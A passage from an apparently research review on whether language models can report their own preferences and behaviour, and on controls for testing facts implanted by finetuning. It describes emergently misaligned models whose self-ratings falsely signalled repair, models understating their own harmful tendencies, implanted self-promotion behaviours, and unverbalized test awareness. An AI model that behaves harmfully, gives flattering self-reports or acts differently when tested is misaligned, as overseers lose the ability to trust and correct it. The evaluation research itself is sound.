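### Reported and revealed weights

"Risk-seeking" is a vague description that a model could arrive at in many ways. Plunkett and colleagues set a harder test by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always shopping for a condo. Two condos differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and Macbeth had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. He chose the condo with the higher total of

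w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where the w's are his weights and the x's are the condo's attributes on a common scale. A negative weight on ceiling height meant that he preferred low ceilings. The finetuning data contained 50 choices by each character and no weights.

The researchers then compared two sets of weights.

1. For the revealed weights, the model made 50 new choices for each character. A logistic regression found the five weights that best predicted these choices.
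2. For the reported weights, the model considered ten more choices in separate conversations. Instead of choosing, it stated how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The researchers averaged the ten answers.

With five attributes for each of 100 characters, this gives 500 pairs of numbers. If x is a revealed weight and y the reported one, their correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

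where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the reports rise and fall exactly in line with the revealed weights and close to 0 if there is no linear relationship. Here is an invented example for one character.

| Attribute | Revealed weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | −20 |
| Natural light | 10 | 30 |
| Quiet | −60 | −70 |
| Walkability | 30 | 10 |

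The correlation of 0.93 would be the same if every reported weight were half as large, so it shows that the model reports its relative preferences well, but not that it gets their strength right.

In the actual experiment, the correlation between reported and revealed weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The weights the original models reported had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the finetuned models' revealed weights, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The finetuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they made choices and reported weights in separate conversations.

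Plunkett and colleagues next finetuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, near the highest value observed in people, about 0.80. The training also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained. So the models had learned something about reporting preferences in general.

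It is less clear that these reports are about the model itself. The model is told to imagine that it is Macbeth, so it may answer correctly by drawing on a latent fact about Macbeth, much as GPT-3.5 inferred which city a code number stood for. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all. Training on the choices may, as a side effect, have disposed the models to give accurate reports.

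### Harmful models that call themselves harmful

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on narrow data, such as insecure code. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's self-reports change when it becomes misaligned and again when it is realigned. They finetuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by finetuning on correct answers or secure code.

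To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts on subjects such as crime and stereotypes. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and kept only the worst reply's score. For the self-rating, the model chose between labels such as "harmless" and "harmful", or rated itself on scales. In one version, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the table averages them over the three sizes.

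| Training data | Stage | Harmfulness | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness, and their self-ratings were also close to zero. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. One scale uses the worst of ten replies and the other uses an average, so only changes in the scores are comparable, not the scores themselves.

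The full-size trivia model's harmfulness fell sharply after the correct answers, from 0.80 to 0.18. The average over all sizes was 0.43, so the two smaller models must still have averaged about 0.55, not far below their earlier 0.60 and 0.73. Yet their self-ratings fell as well. A developer who relied on self-ratings would have concluded that the repair had worked on all three models, when it had worked mostly on the full-size one.

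Vaugrante and colleagues recommend self-reports only as a supplement to tests of behaviour. They acknowledge that a model trained on bad data may learn to describe itself as bad without examining its own behaviour.

### A prediction that never consults the model

Suppose a model predicts that it will give in to a pushy user more often on moral questions than on arithmetic, and tests confirm it. If nearly every AI assistant behaves this way, the model may only be describing AI assistants in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) developed a way to check for this and applied it to 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Unlike the models above, these models had no newly trained behaviour to report.

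The researchers used nine tests of behaviour, including tests of discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. Each test covers many conditions. In the test of giving in to users, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts this rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

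The cross-model baseline replaces the model's prediction with the average measured rate of the other models. It uses no information from the model under test, so it can't reflect self-knowledge. For Llama 3.3 70B in the test of giving in to users, the baseline had a correlation of 0.37 with the model's behaviour. When asked directly, Llama predicted a rate of zero for every subject. Even after it had seen the exact test questions, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.20.

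The baseline also shows how much there is for self-knowledge to explain. Let r_pool be the baseline's correlation with a model's measured rates, and c the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share of reliable variation specific to the model is roughly

1 − (r_pool / c)²

If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is about 44 percent. The share was about 4 percent for exam performance, because the models found the same subjects hard, but as much as 97 percent for tests of whether agents follow company policies. Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper bound, since a model may not be able to report all of this variation.

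Since the baseline uses real measurements, it has an advantage over any model that only answers questions. Asking the model about "capable AI agents in general" gives a fairer comparison. The table shows correlations averaged over all the tests.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
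| Model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

With the test questions available, each model's answers about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). After accounting for the cross-model baseline, these answers added a little information, but it could have come from reading the questions well. Three larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not report on themselves significantly better than the smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

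The score of 0.04 is so low partly because of how models interpret the question. In a follow-up experiment, 72 percent of answers were exactly zero when the question was about "you", compared with 49 percent when the same question was about AI agents. A model asked how often it would give in may be stating a policy ("I would not") rather than estimating a rate, and giving the same answer for every condition scores zero. These answers also made the models look better than they were. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they gave estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

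### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They chose the acquiescence gap, a trait that varies a good deal between models. If a model expresses a given attitude 80 percent of the time when that means answering "yes" but 50 percent of the time when it means answering "no", its gap is 30 points. In each training prompt, they listed some example questions and asked how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer with "yes". The training answer was the rate they had measured for that model.

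Finetuning a model on its past behaviour can change that behaviour, so the researchers measured it again afterwards, on categories of question they had left out of training. The table shows how well the models' predicted gaps matched the measured gaps.

| Model | Before training | After, against new behaviour | After, against old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
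| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour. But Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so it was partly describing how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar draw the same conclusion about Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but their figures, as labelled, indicate the opposite.

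Little of this carried over to other tests. Gemma's self-reports about discrimination improved by 0.41, but predictions of Gemma's behaviour based on other models also improved by 0.12, because finetuning had made Gemma more typical. The remaining 0.29 could be self-knowledge. The corresponding gains for the other three models were between 0.07 and 0.14, and there was no consistent improvement on exam performance or giving in to users.

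The researchers also tried the training method from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which a model learns to predict properties of its own reply to a single prompt, such as the second word. *Looking Inward* found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it, and that it adjusted its predictions when its behaviour changed. The paper presented this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model that only that model can use.

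In the new experiment, the method raised Llama's accuracy at predicting single replies from 46 to 74 percent, but its average score for reporting its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason, which they haven't tested. A model's next reply depends on activations that are already present when it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect them to an answer, whereas a rate over hundreds of situations isn't present in any single forward pass. If they're right, success at predicting one reply is little evidence that a model can describe its habits.

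### Accurate reports that come late

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models for the difference between accurate and inaccurate reports. They repeated the experiment with Macbeth and the other characters on the open-weight Qwen3 models. They call the correlation between revealed and reported weights "faithfulness". Because they compute it for each character separately and then average, their figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.54 for GPT-4o.

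Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, learned to make the right choices. When the researchers trained all the layers, only the 32B model also began to report its preferences accurately, and it did so late in training. The table compares two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during a single training run.

| Checkpoint | Choices against intended weights | Reports against choices |
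|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model used its preferences well but could hardly describe them. Nothing in the data between the two checkpoints taught it to describe them.

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the LoRA corrections layer by layer, starting with the earliest layers in one experiment and the latest in another. They found the point at which the model's choices and reports matched the intended weights only half as well as before. This point came five or six layers earlier at the later checkpoint. The preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers, which may have allowed the layers that turn information into words to use them. This resembles Dai and colleagues' proposal that a model may store a new fact where its reasoning can't use it.

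The researchers then tested the idea on the 14B model, which had failed to report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from training fewer weights. The 14B model's improvement also means that 32 billion weights is not a strict minimum for accurate reports.

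Accurate reports don't always emerge late, either. In tests of two Gemma 4 models, only the larger one, with 31 billion weights, reported accurately. In its training runs, accurate reports either developed alongside the choices or didn't develop at all. When the researchers let the Qwen3 32B checkpoints reason in writing, the reports stayed fairly accurate throughout, though this comes from one training run. Some results remain unexplained, such as the 4B and 8B models' tendency to report the opposite of their choices.

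A model's report can be accurate even if the report and the model's choice have different causes. Atkinson and colleagues therefore trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. In each pair, the adapter built on the earlier checkpoint gave inaccurate reports, and the one built on the later checkpoint gave accurate ones. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't.

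They also kept only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of their full effect. This is more direct evidence that choices and reports depend on the same weights.

But every accurate adapter was built on the checkpoint with more training, so the extra training could have increased the overlap for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A comparison of 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, which avoids this problem, found a correlation of only 0.20 between overlap and accuracy, and the data barely exclude zero. The two groups also share part of the same range of scores, so the method can't reliably determine whether a particular model's report is accurate.

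### What could make a report accurate

Most of what ordinary models report about themselves is best explained as a generic answer that happens to fit. That can't explain how finetuned models that learned opposite attitudes to risk reported them correctly, or the results with random weights. So the studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Finetuning makes a model differ from the typical one, and some models can report that difference. Blandfort and Pawar's models had no such recent change to report, and they had to predict how their behaviour varied across dozens of situations.

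A general shift in character could explain why models describe themselves as risk-seeking or harmful. Training on risky choices may make a model more like a bold person, and a bold person would call himself bold. The model wouldn't need to examine its own choices to do the same. This would also explain why models can name a broad trait but not a trigger, since boldness has no connection to the word "SUDO". The smaller GPT-4.1 models fit this account too, because the second round of training could have restored their self-descriptions more fully than their behaviour.

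Experiments with steering vectors show that a model's self-description can change without a matching change in its behaviour, and vice versa. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, without finetuning them, and gave them personality questionnaires and two gambling games. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but did not change the play in any. The play changed in all 16 comparisons when the vectors were built from the models' own choices, but these vectors had only weak effects on the questionnaires. Combining one vector of each kind, with one of them reversed, made a model describe itself as cautious while gambling more, or as risk-taking while gambling less, in 69 to 89 percent of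 combinations.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a single vector made Gemma describe itself as risk-seeking. But Kocielnik and colleagues built each choice vector from one game, and it kept only 7 percent of its effect in the other game. Each vector may have captured a habit, such as turning over more cards, rather than a taste for risk, and a questionnaire about character wouldn't reveal such a habit.

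*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can report risk-seeking even when training changes only a steering vector, and concludes that such reports rely at least partly on introspection. But a vector that shifts the model's character would also produce such reports. The random weights are better evidence, because a general change of character wouldn't explain how a model could report that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and cares little about natural light. Together with the overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found, the random-weight results suggest that some reports draw on the same stored preferences as the model's choices. That is a limited kind of access to internal states, and it may be no different from how a model retrieves a latent fact about a city.

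## How should the tests be built so that a disagreement can be read?

When a finetuned model states a fact reliably but often fails to use it, the cause may be the model or the tasks. An evaluator can distinguish these causes by giving the same tasks to the original model, first without the fact and then with the fact in its prompt. The evaluator can also ask the finetuned model about false facts it never trained on, because finetuning can make a model more likely to accept false claims in general. Even with these controls, the choice of scoring rules can turn a small measured gap between stating the fact and using it into a large one.

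### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose the tarvium model answers 95 percent of direct questions correctly but passes only 45 of 100 downstream tasks, such as writing the casting program.

The first control is to give the 100 tasks to the original model, which has no information about tarvium. It passes 5 percent of them, by luck or general caution. This is the floor. The second is the fact-in-prompt control. Its score is the ceiling, because it shows how often the original model can do these tasks once it has the fact. If s is the finetuned model's score, f the floor and c the ceiling, finetuning achieved this share of the possible gain:

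u = (s − f) / (c − f)

The table works this out for two possible ceilings.

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 95% | 95% |
| Downstream test, finetuned model | 45% | 45% |
| Floor | 5% | 5% |
| Ceiling | 50% | 90% |
| Share of the possible gain | 40/45 = 0.89 | 40/85 = 0.47 |

The raw gap is 50 points in both columns. On the hard tasks, the original model fails half the time even when it can read the fact, so difficulty accounts for most of the gap. The finetuned model uses the fact nearly as well as a model that can read it. On the easy tasks, a model that can read the fact passes 90 percent of the time, and the finetuned model gets less than half the benefit of reading it. It then makes sense to look for a cause in the training, such as documents that all word the fact the same way.

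The share is sensitive to noise. If the ceiling is measured at 50 percent on 100 tasks, the true ceiling could easily be 40 or 60 percent, which would put u anywhere from 1.14 to 0.73. A value above 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, because thousands of training documents can include consequences of the fact that are missing from a one-sentence prompt. But if the ceiling is close to the floor, u is almost meaningless and the evaluator needs easier tasks.

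When the fact is false, the original model may fail the test because it rejects the claim. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B without finetuning it. The model acted on them in 30 percent of replies, but in only 8 percent without crediting the prompt. Neither figure is a good measure of how hard the questions were. To measure that, the evaluator should tell the model to assume that the claim is true, and should accept replies that credit the prompt.

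The ceiling also applies only if the finetuned model has kept the original model's skills. In one experiment in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), a version of Qwen3-14B solved 82 percent of a set of school mathematics problems before SDF and only 3 percent after. A model this badly damaged would fail any task that involves arithmetic, however well it had learned the fact, though the damage was milder in most of the paper's other experiments. The evaluator can check for such damage by giving the finetuned model the fact in its prompt too. If it still fails tasks that the original model passes with the same prompt, finetuning has probably damaged a skill that the tasks require.

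### Metals that nobody trained it on

The floor shows what the original model would have answered, but finetuning can change a model's answers in ways unrelated to the fact. To detect this, the evaluator can ask the finetuned model about velquite, a second invented metal that appears nowhere in its training data.

Nutter and colleagues found a good reason to do so. They used SDF to give Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B one of four behaviours from *AuditBench*, such as self-promotion. They then asked the models whether each of about 150 unrelated people, companies, places, AI systems and objects was real. Some were real, some came from well-known fiction, and some were made up by the researchers, such as a drug called tavoxidine. A typical prompt was "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to "real". They defined separation as the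 average for real things minus the average for invented ones, so a model that tells them apart perfectly scores 100 points.

| Model | Original | After SDF | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 31 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 23 | 66 |

The probability Qwen gave to famous fiction being real also rose, from 1 to 55 percent for Harry Potter and from 3 to 53 percent for the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*.

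As a remedy, Nutter and colleagues propose grafting, which trains the LoRA correction on the version of the model from before chat training, then adds it to the finished chat model. A simpler remedy is the marker that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of each synthetic document. It cut the average probability Qwen gave to the invented things being real from 59 to 28 percent, but it also weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to implant. The amount of drift also depends on the training data. When the researchers implanted five false facts instead of behaviours, Qwen's separation fell only from 87 to 67 points.

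Nutter and colleagues asked only whether things exist, but the same drift would probably also lead to more "yes" answers to questions about facts. Before finetuning, a model might answer "no" to "Does tarvium melt when cooled?" partly because it has no record of such a metal. If finetuning makes it treat unfamiliar names as real, that reason no longer applies, and it may start answering "yes" about both tarvium and velquite.

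Suppose the original model answers "yes" 10 percent of the time for either metal. After finetuning, it answers "yes" 90 percent of the time for tarvium and 60 percent for velquite. The rate for tarvium rose by 80 points, but only 30 of those are specific to tarvium. The other 50 could come from a general tendency to agree, or from the model having inferred that invented metals melt when cooled. To separate these explanations, the evaluator should include control claims of another kind, such as that velquite dissolves in milk. The evaluator can also ask whether tarvium melts when *heated*, because a model that answers "yes" to both versions is probably just agreeing.

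It is unclear how much the drift changes the models' internal representations. Nutter and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activations, and the probes' scores for real and invented things moved closer together too. But in Qwen, this was mainly because the scores for real things fell, from 76 to 60 percent. The scores for invented things rose only slightly, from 45 to 50 percent. The model may therefore be more likely to call an invented drug real without representing it very differently.

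A control metal is useful only if the model has no information about it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates synthetic names from the letter patterns of real names in the same field, removes any that match a real drug, disease or English word, and inserts the rest at random into the sentence templates used for real facts. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checked names of this kind against the Pile, the text collection its models were trained on. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times and the median synthetic name at most twice. Most developers don't publish their training data, so evaluators can usually only search the web instead.

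A second floor can come from a model finetuned on similar documents about other invented facts. *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that training on fictional documents improved a model's answers to questions about them, but some results suggested the model was relying on the general character of the fictional text. If a model trained on documents about velquite also gets better at questions about tarvium, the improvement can't come from learning facts about tarvium.

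### Keeping the test away from the training text

An evaluator wants the downstream test to be unlike the training data. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes ways to make the two more alike. The researchers wanted their models to act on implanted facts, but the models often ignored those facts in downstream tests, even though they recalled them well when asked directly. The most effective remedy was to copy the test prompts to the start of the training documents, although this badly damaged some models as chat assistants. Another was to write documents closer to the test. If the test asked the model to rewrite TypeScript code, a general statement that EU regulators prefer defensive programming could become a specific rule about rewriting TypeScript services.

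These methods make sense if the model only has to act on the fact in that one setting. But they bring the test closer to the training data, so a higher score is weaker evidence that the model can use the fact in other settings.

An evaluator can screen for overlap automatically. Sutradhar and Roger removed any test fact whose text had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with a training fact, and an evaluator could filter test questions the same way. But two texts can share a giveaway detail without being similar overall. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in Apollo's synthetic documents. A test question that mentions a Sarah Chen might trigger recall of the implanted story when an ordinary request would not.

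Before comparing two models' gaps between direct and downstream scores, the evaluator should check that both models were trained on the same kind of text. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that facts generalise much better from questions and answers than from articles. Training on questions and answers also gives a model practice in the format of the direct test.

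### Checking the parts before the whole

If a task requires several facts, missing one is enough to fail. A model that gets each fact right 90 percent of the time and combines facts perfectly would still correctly answer only about 66 percent (0.9⁴) of questions that require four. Someone who compared the two scores might wrongly conclude that the model is bad at combining facts.

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) excludes such failures from the count by requiring each question to pass two checks, which it calls gates.

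1. For the stability gate, the researchers ask for each component fact in several wordings. The model has to answer correctly every time.
2. For the sub-question gate, they ask about each fact separately, in the form in which the full question needs it. The model has to get all of these right as well.

They ask the full question only after that, such as one that requires putting four historical events in order. A wrong answer counts as a failure of composition only if the question passed both checks.

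The stability gate removed 15 to 44 percent of the cases that had passed the sub-question gate, depending on the model. It also showed that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how well they combine it. Three models recalled single facts with 88 to 90 percent reliability, but they failed 0, 12 and 47 percent of questions about the order of two events. Each failure rate is based on at most 25 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

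Yu and colleagues also ran a version of the fact-in-prompt control. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions about invented families, places and quantities, with all the necessary facts in the prompt. Only 36 of 165 cases passed the sub-question gate. The paper reports that the model failed the full question in 88.9 percent of those 36, but its breakdown by question type adds up to 28 failures, or 78 percent. By either figure, the model usually couldn't combine facts that it had just read and could report one at a time. If a finetuned model failed the same questions without the facts in its prompt, the failure would therefore be almost no evidence that it had stored them badly.

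The result comes from one small model and a few cases, and the researchers applied only one of the two gates. The full method also makes models harder to compare, because different models pass the gates on different questions, and one model's failure rate may be based on easier questions than another's. Comparing models only on the questions that all of them passed would solve this, but might leave very few questions.

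### How the marking changes the verdict

Leaving ambiguous replies out of the scores can reverse a comparison. Suppose a judge marks 100 replies from each of two models trained on the same false fact.

| | False version | True version | Ambiguous | Score without ambiguous replies | Score over all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% | 40% |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 60% |

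Model A appears to have the stronger belief if the evaluator discards ambiguous replies, but model B does if the evaluator keeps them. Slocum's team told its judges to also class a reply as ambiguous if it substantially supported both versions, as did Sutradhar and Roger. Discarding ambiguous replies would therefore hide a model that accepts an old fact and a new one together. Sutradhar and Roger avoided this problem by dividing by the same number of questions for every model.

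It is safest to report correct, incorrect and declined answers separately. Finetuning made Slocum and colleagues' model decline far fewer questions, so leaving out refusals would mean comparing its scores before and after finetuning on different sets of questions. Marking every refusal wrong can also be unfair. The judge that Yu and colleagues used marked 46 of 50 replies wrong when models correctly said they had insufficient evidence about fictional people and places.

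That judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was generally too strict. Yu and colleagues compared its decisions on 225 answers with those of one human marker. When it accepted an answer, the human agreed 89 percent of the time, but it accepted only 56 percent of the answers that the human considered right. That share was 72 percent for one model's answers and 24 percent for another's, a gap large enough to make two equally good models look different. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge probably makes fewer mistakes in ordinary marking.

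The share u has a useful property here. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction a of good replies and a fraction b of bad ones. A true score of t then appears as

b + (a − b)t

If a and b are the same for the finetuned model, the floor and the ceiling, both differences in the formula for u shrink by the same factor, so u doesn't change. But u changes if the judge is harsher on one model's style than on another's, so a human should check some replies from each of the three conditions.

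Strict marking can also make a change in format look like a gain in knowledge. In *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, researchers at Columbia University used reinforcement learning to improve how OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B answers trivia questions. The share of replies that matched the reference answer exactly rose from 36.5 to 63.6 percent. When a language model extracted the answer from each reply before marking, the score rose only from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. The training gave full credit only for exact matches, so much of the 27-point gain probably came from learning to reply in the expected form.

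Formatting and scoring problems can also make a model appear to fail. Yu and colleagues re-examined 251 apparent failures of composition and attributed 70 of them to such problems. But lenient marking can give a model credit for repeating a fact without answering the question, as the Zorvathine experiments showed.

### With and without written reasoning

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that written reasoning can help even with plain recall, and the Columbia researchers saw the same effect. When they made GPT-OSS-20B answer immediately, it got 45.2 percent of the questions in one trivia collection right, compared with 60.1 percent when it could reason first. On a second collection, its score rose from 24.6 to 30.7 percent. Telling it to think step by step added about one more point on each. The smallest model they tested, with 1.5 billion weights, gained less than one point from reasoning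 on either collection.

The evaluator should use the same reasoning setting for both tests. If the model reasons before answering the direct questions but has to write the casting program immediately, part of the gap between the results comes from that difference.

Reasoning can help even more when a model has to combine facts. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, it corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures on questions that had passed both gates, but its reliability on single facts fell from 87.7 to 82.3 percent. These facts, like the trivia, came from the models' original training, and the effects could be larger or smaller for facts learned in finetuning.

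Running both tests in both settings gives the most information. If the tarvium model writes a correct program only after reasoning, it has learned the fact but can't connect it to the task internally. That may be good enough for a laboratory that always lets the model reason, but not for one that needs immediate answers.

It is still unclear whether a model answers factual questions differently when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic documents to study models that recognise a test without mentioning it, but it doesn't show that this recognition changes knowledge scores. Recognition is most likely to matter for a model that has learned to withhold a fact. As a precaution, the evaluator can word downstream tasks as ordinary requests.

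### Which test for which question

The right test depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. It should always be a measure that the training didn't reward, since a model can learn to satisfy a measure of belief without its beliefs changing.

| Question | Test to run | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model produce the fact? | Open questions in several wordings | Original model on the same questions |
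| Can it recognise a fact that it doesn't produce? | Multiple choice with the options in several orders, corrected for guessing | Original model, and distractors from the same training data |
| Can it use the fact? | Tasks unlike the training documents | Original model with and without the fact in its prompt |
| Can it combine several new facts? | The full question, after the model has passed both gates | Original model with all the facts in its prompt |
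| Has it accepted this false fact in particular? | Questions about the fact, followed by a challenge | The same questions about false facts it never trained on |
| Is it withholding the fact? | Tasks that depend on the fact, whatever it answers when asked | A similar model that never learned the fact |
| Can it describe its own behaviour? | Self-reports compared with measured behaviour | Predictions based on how other models behave |
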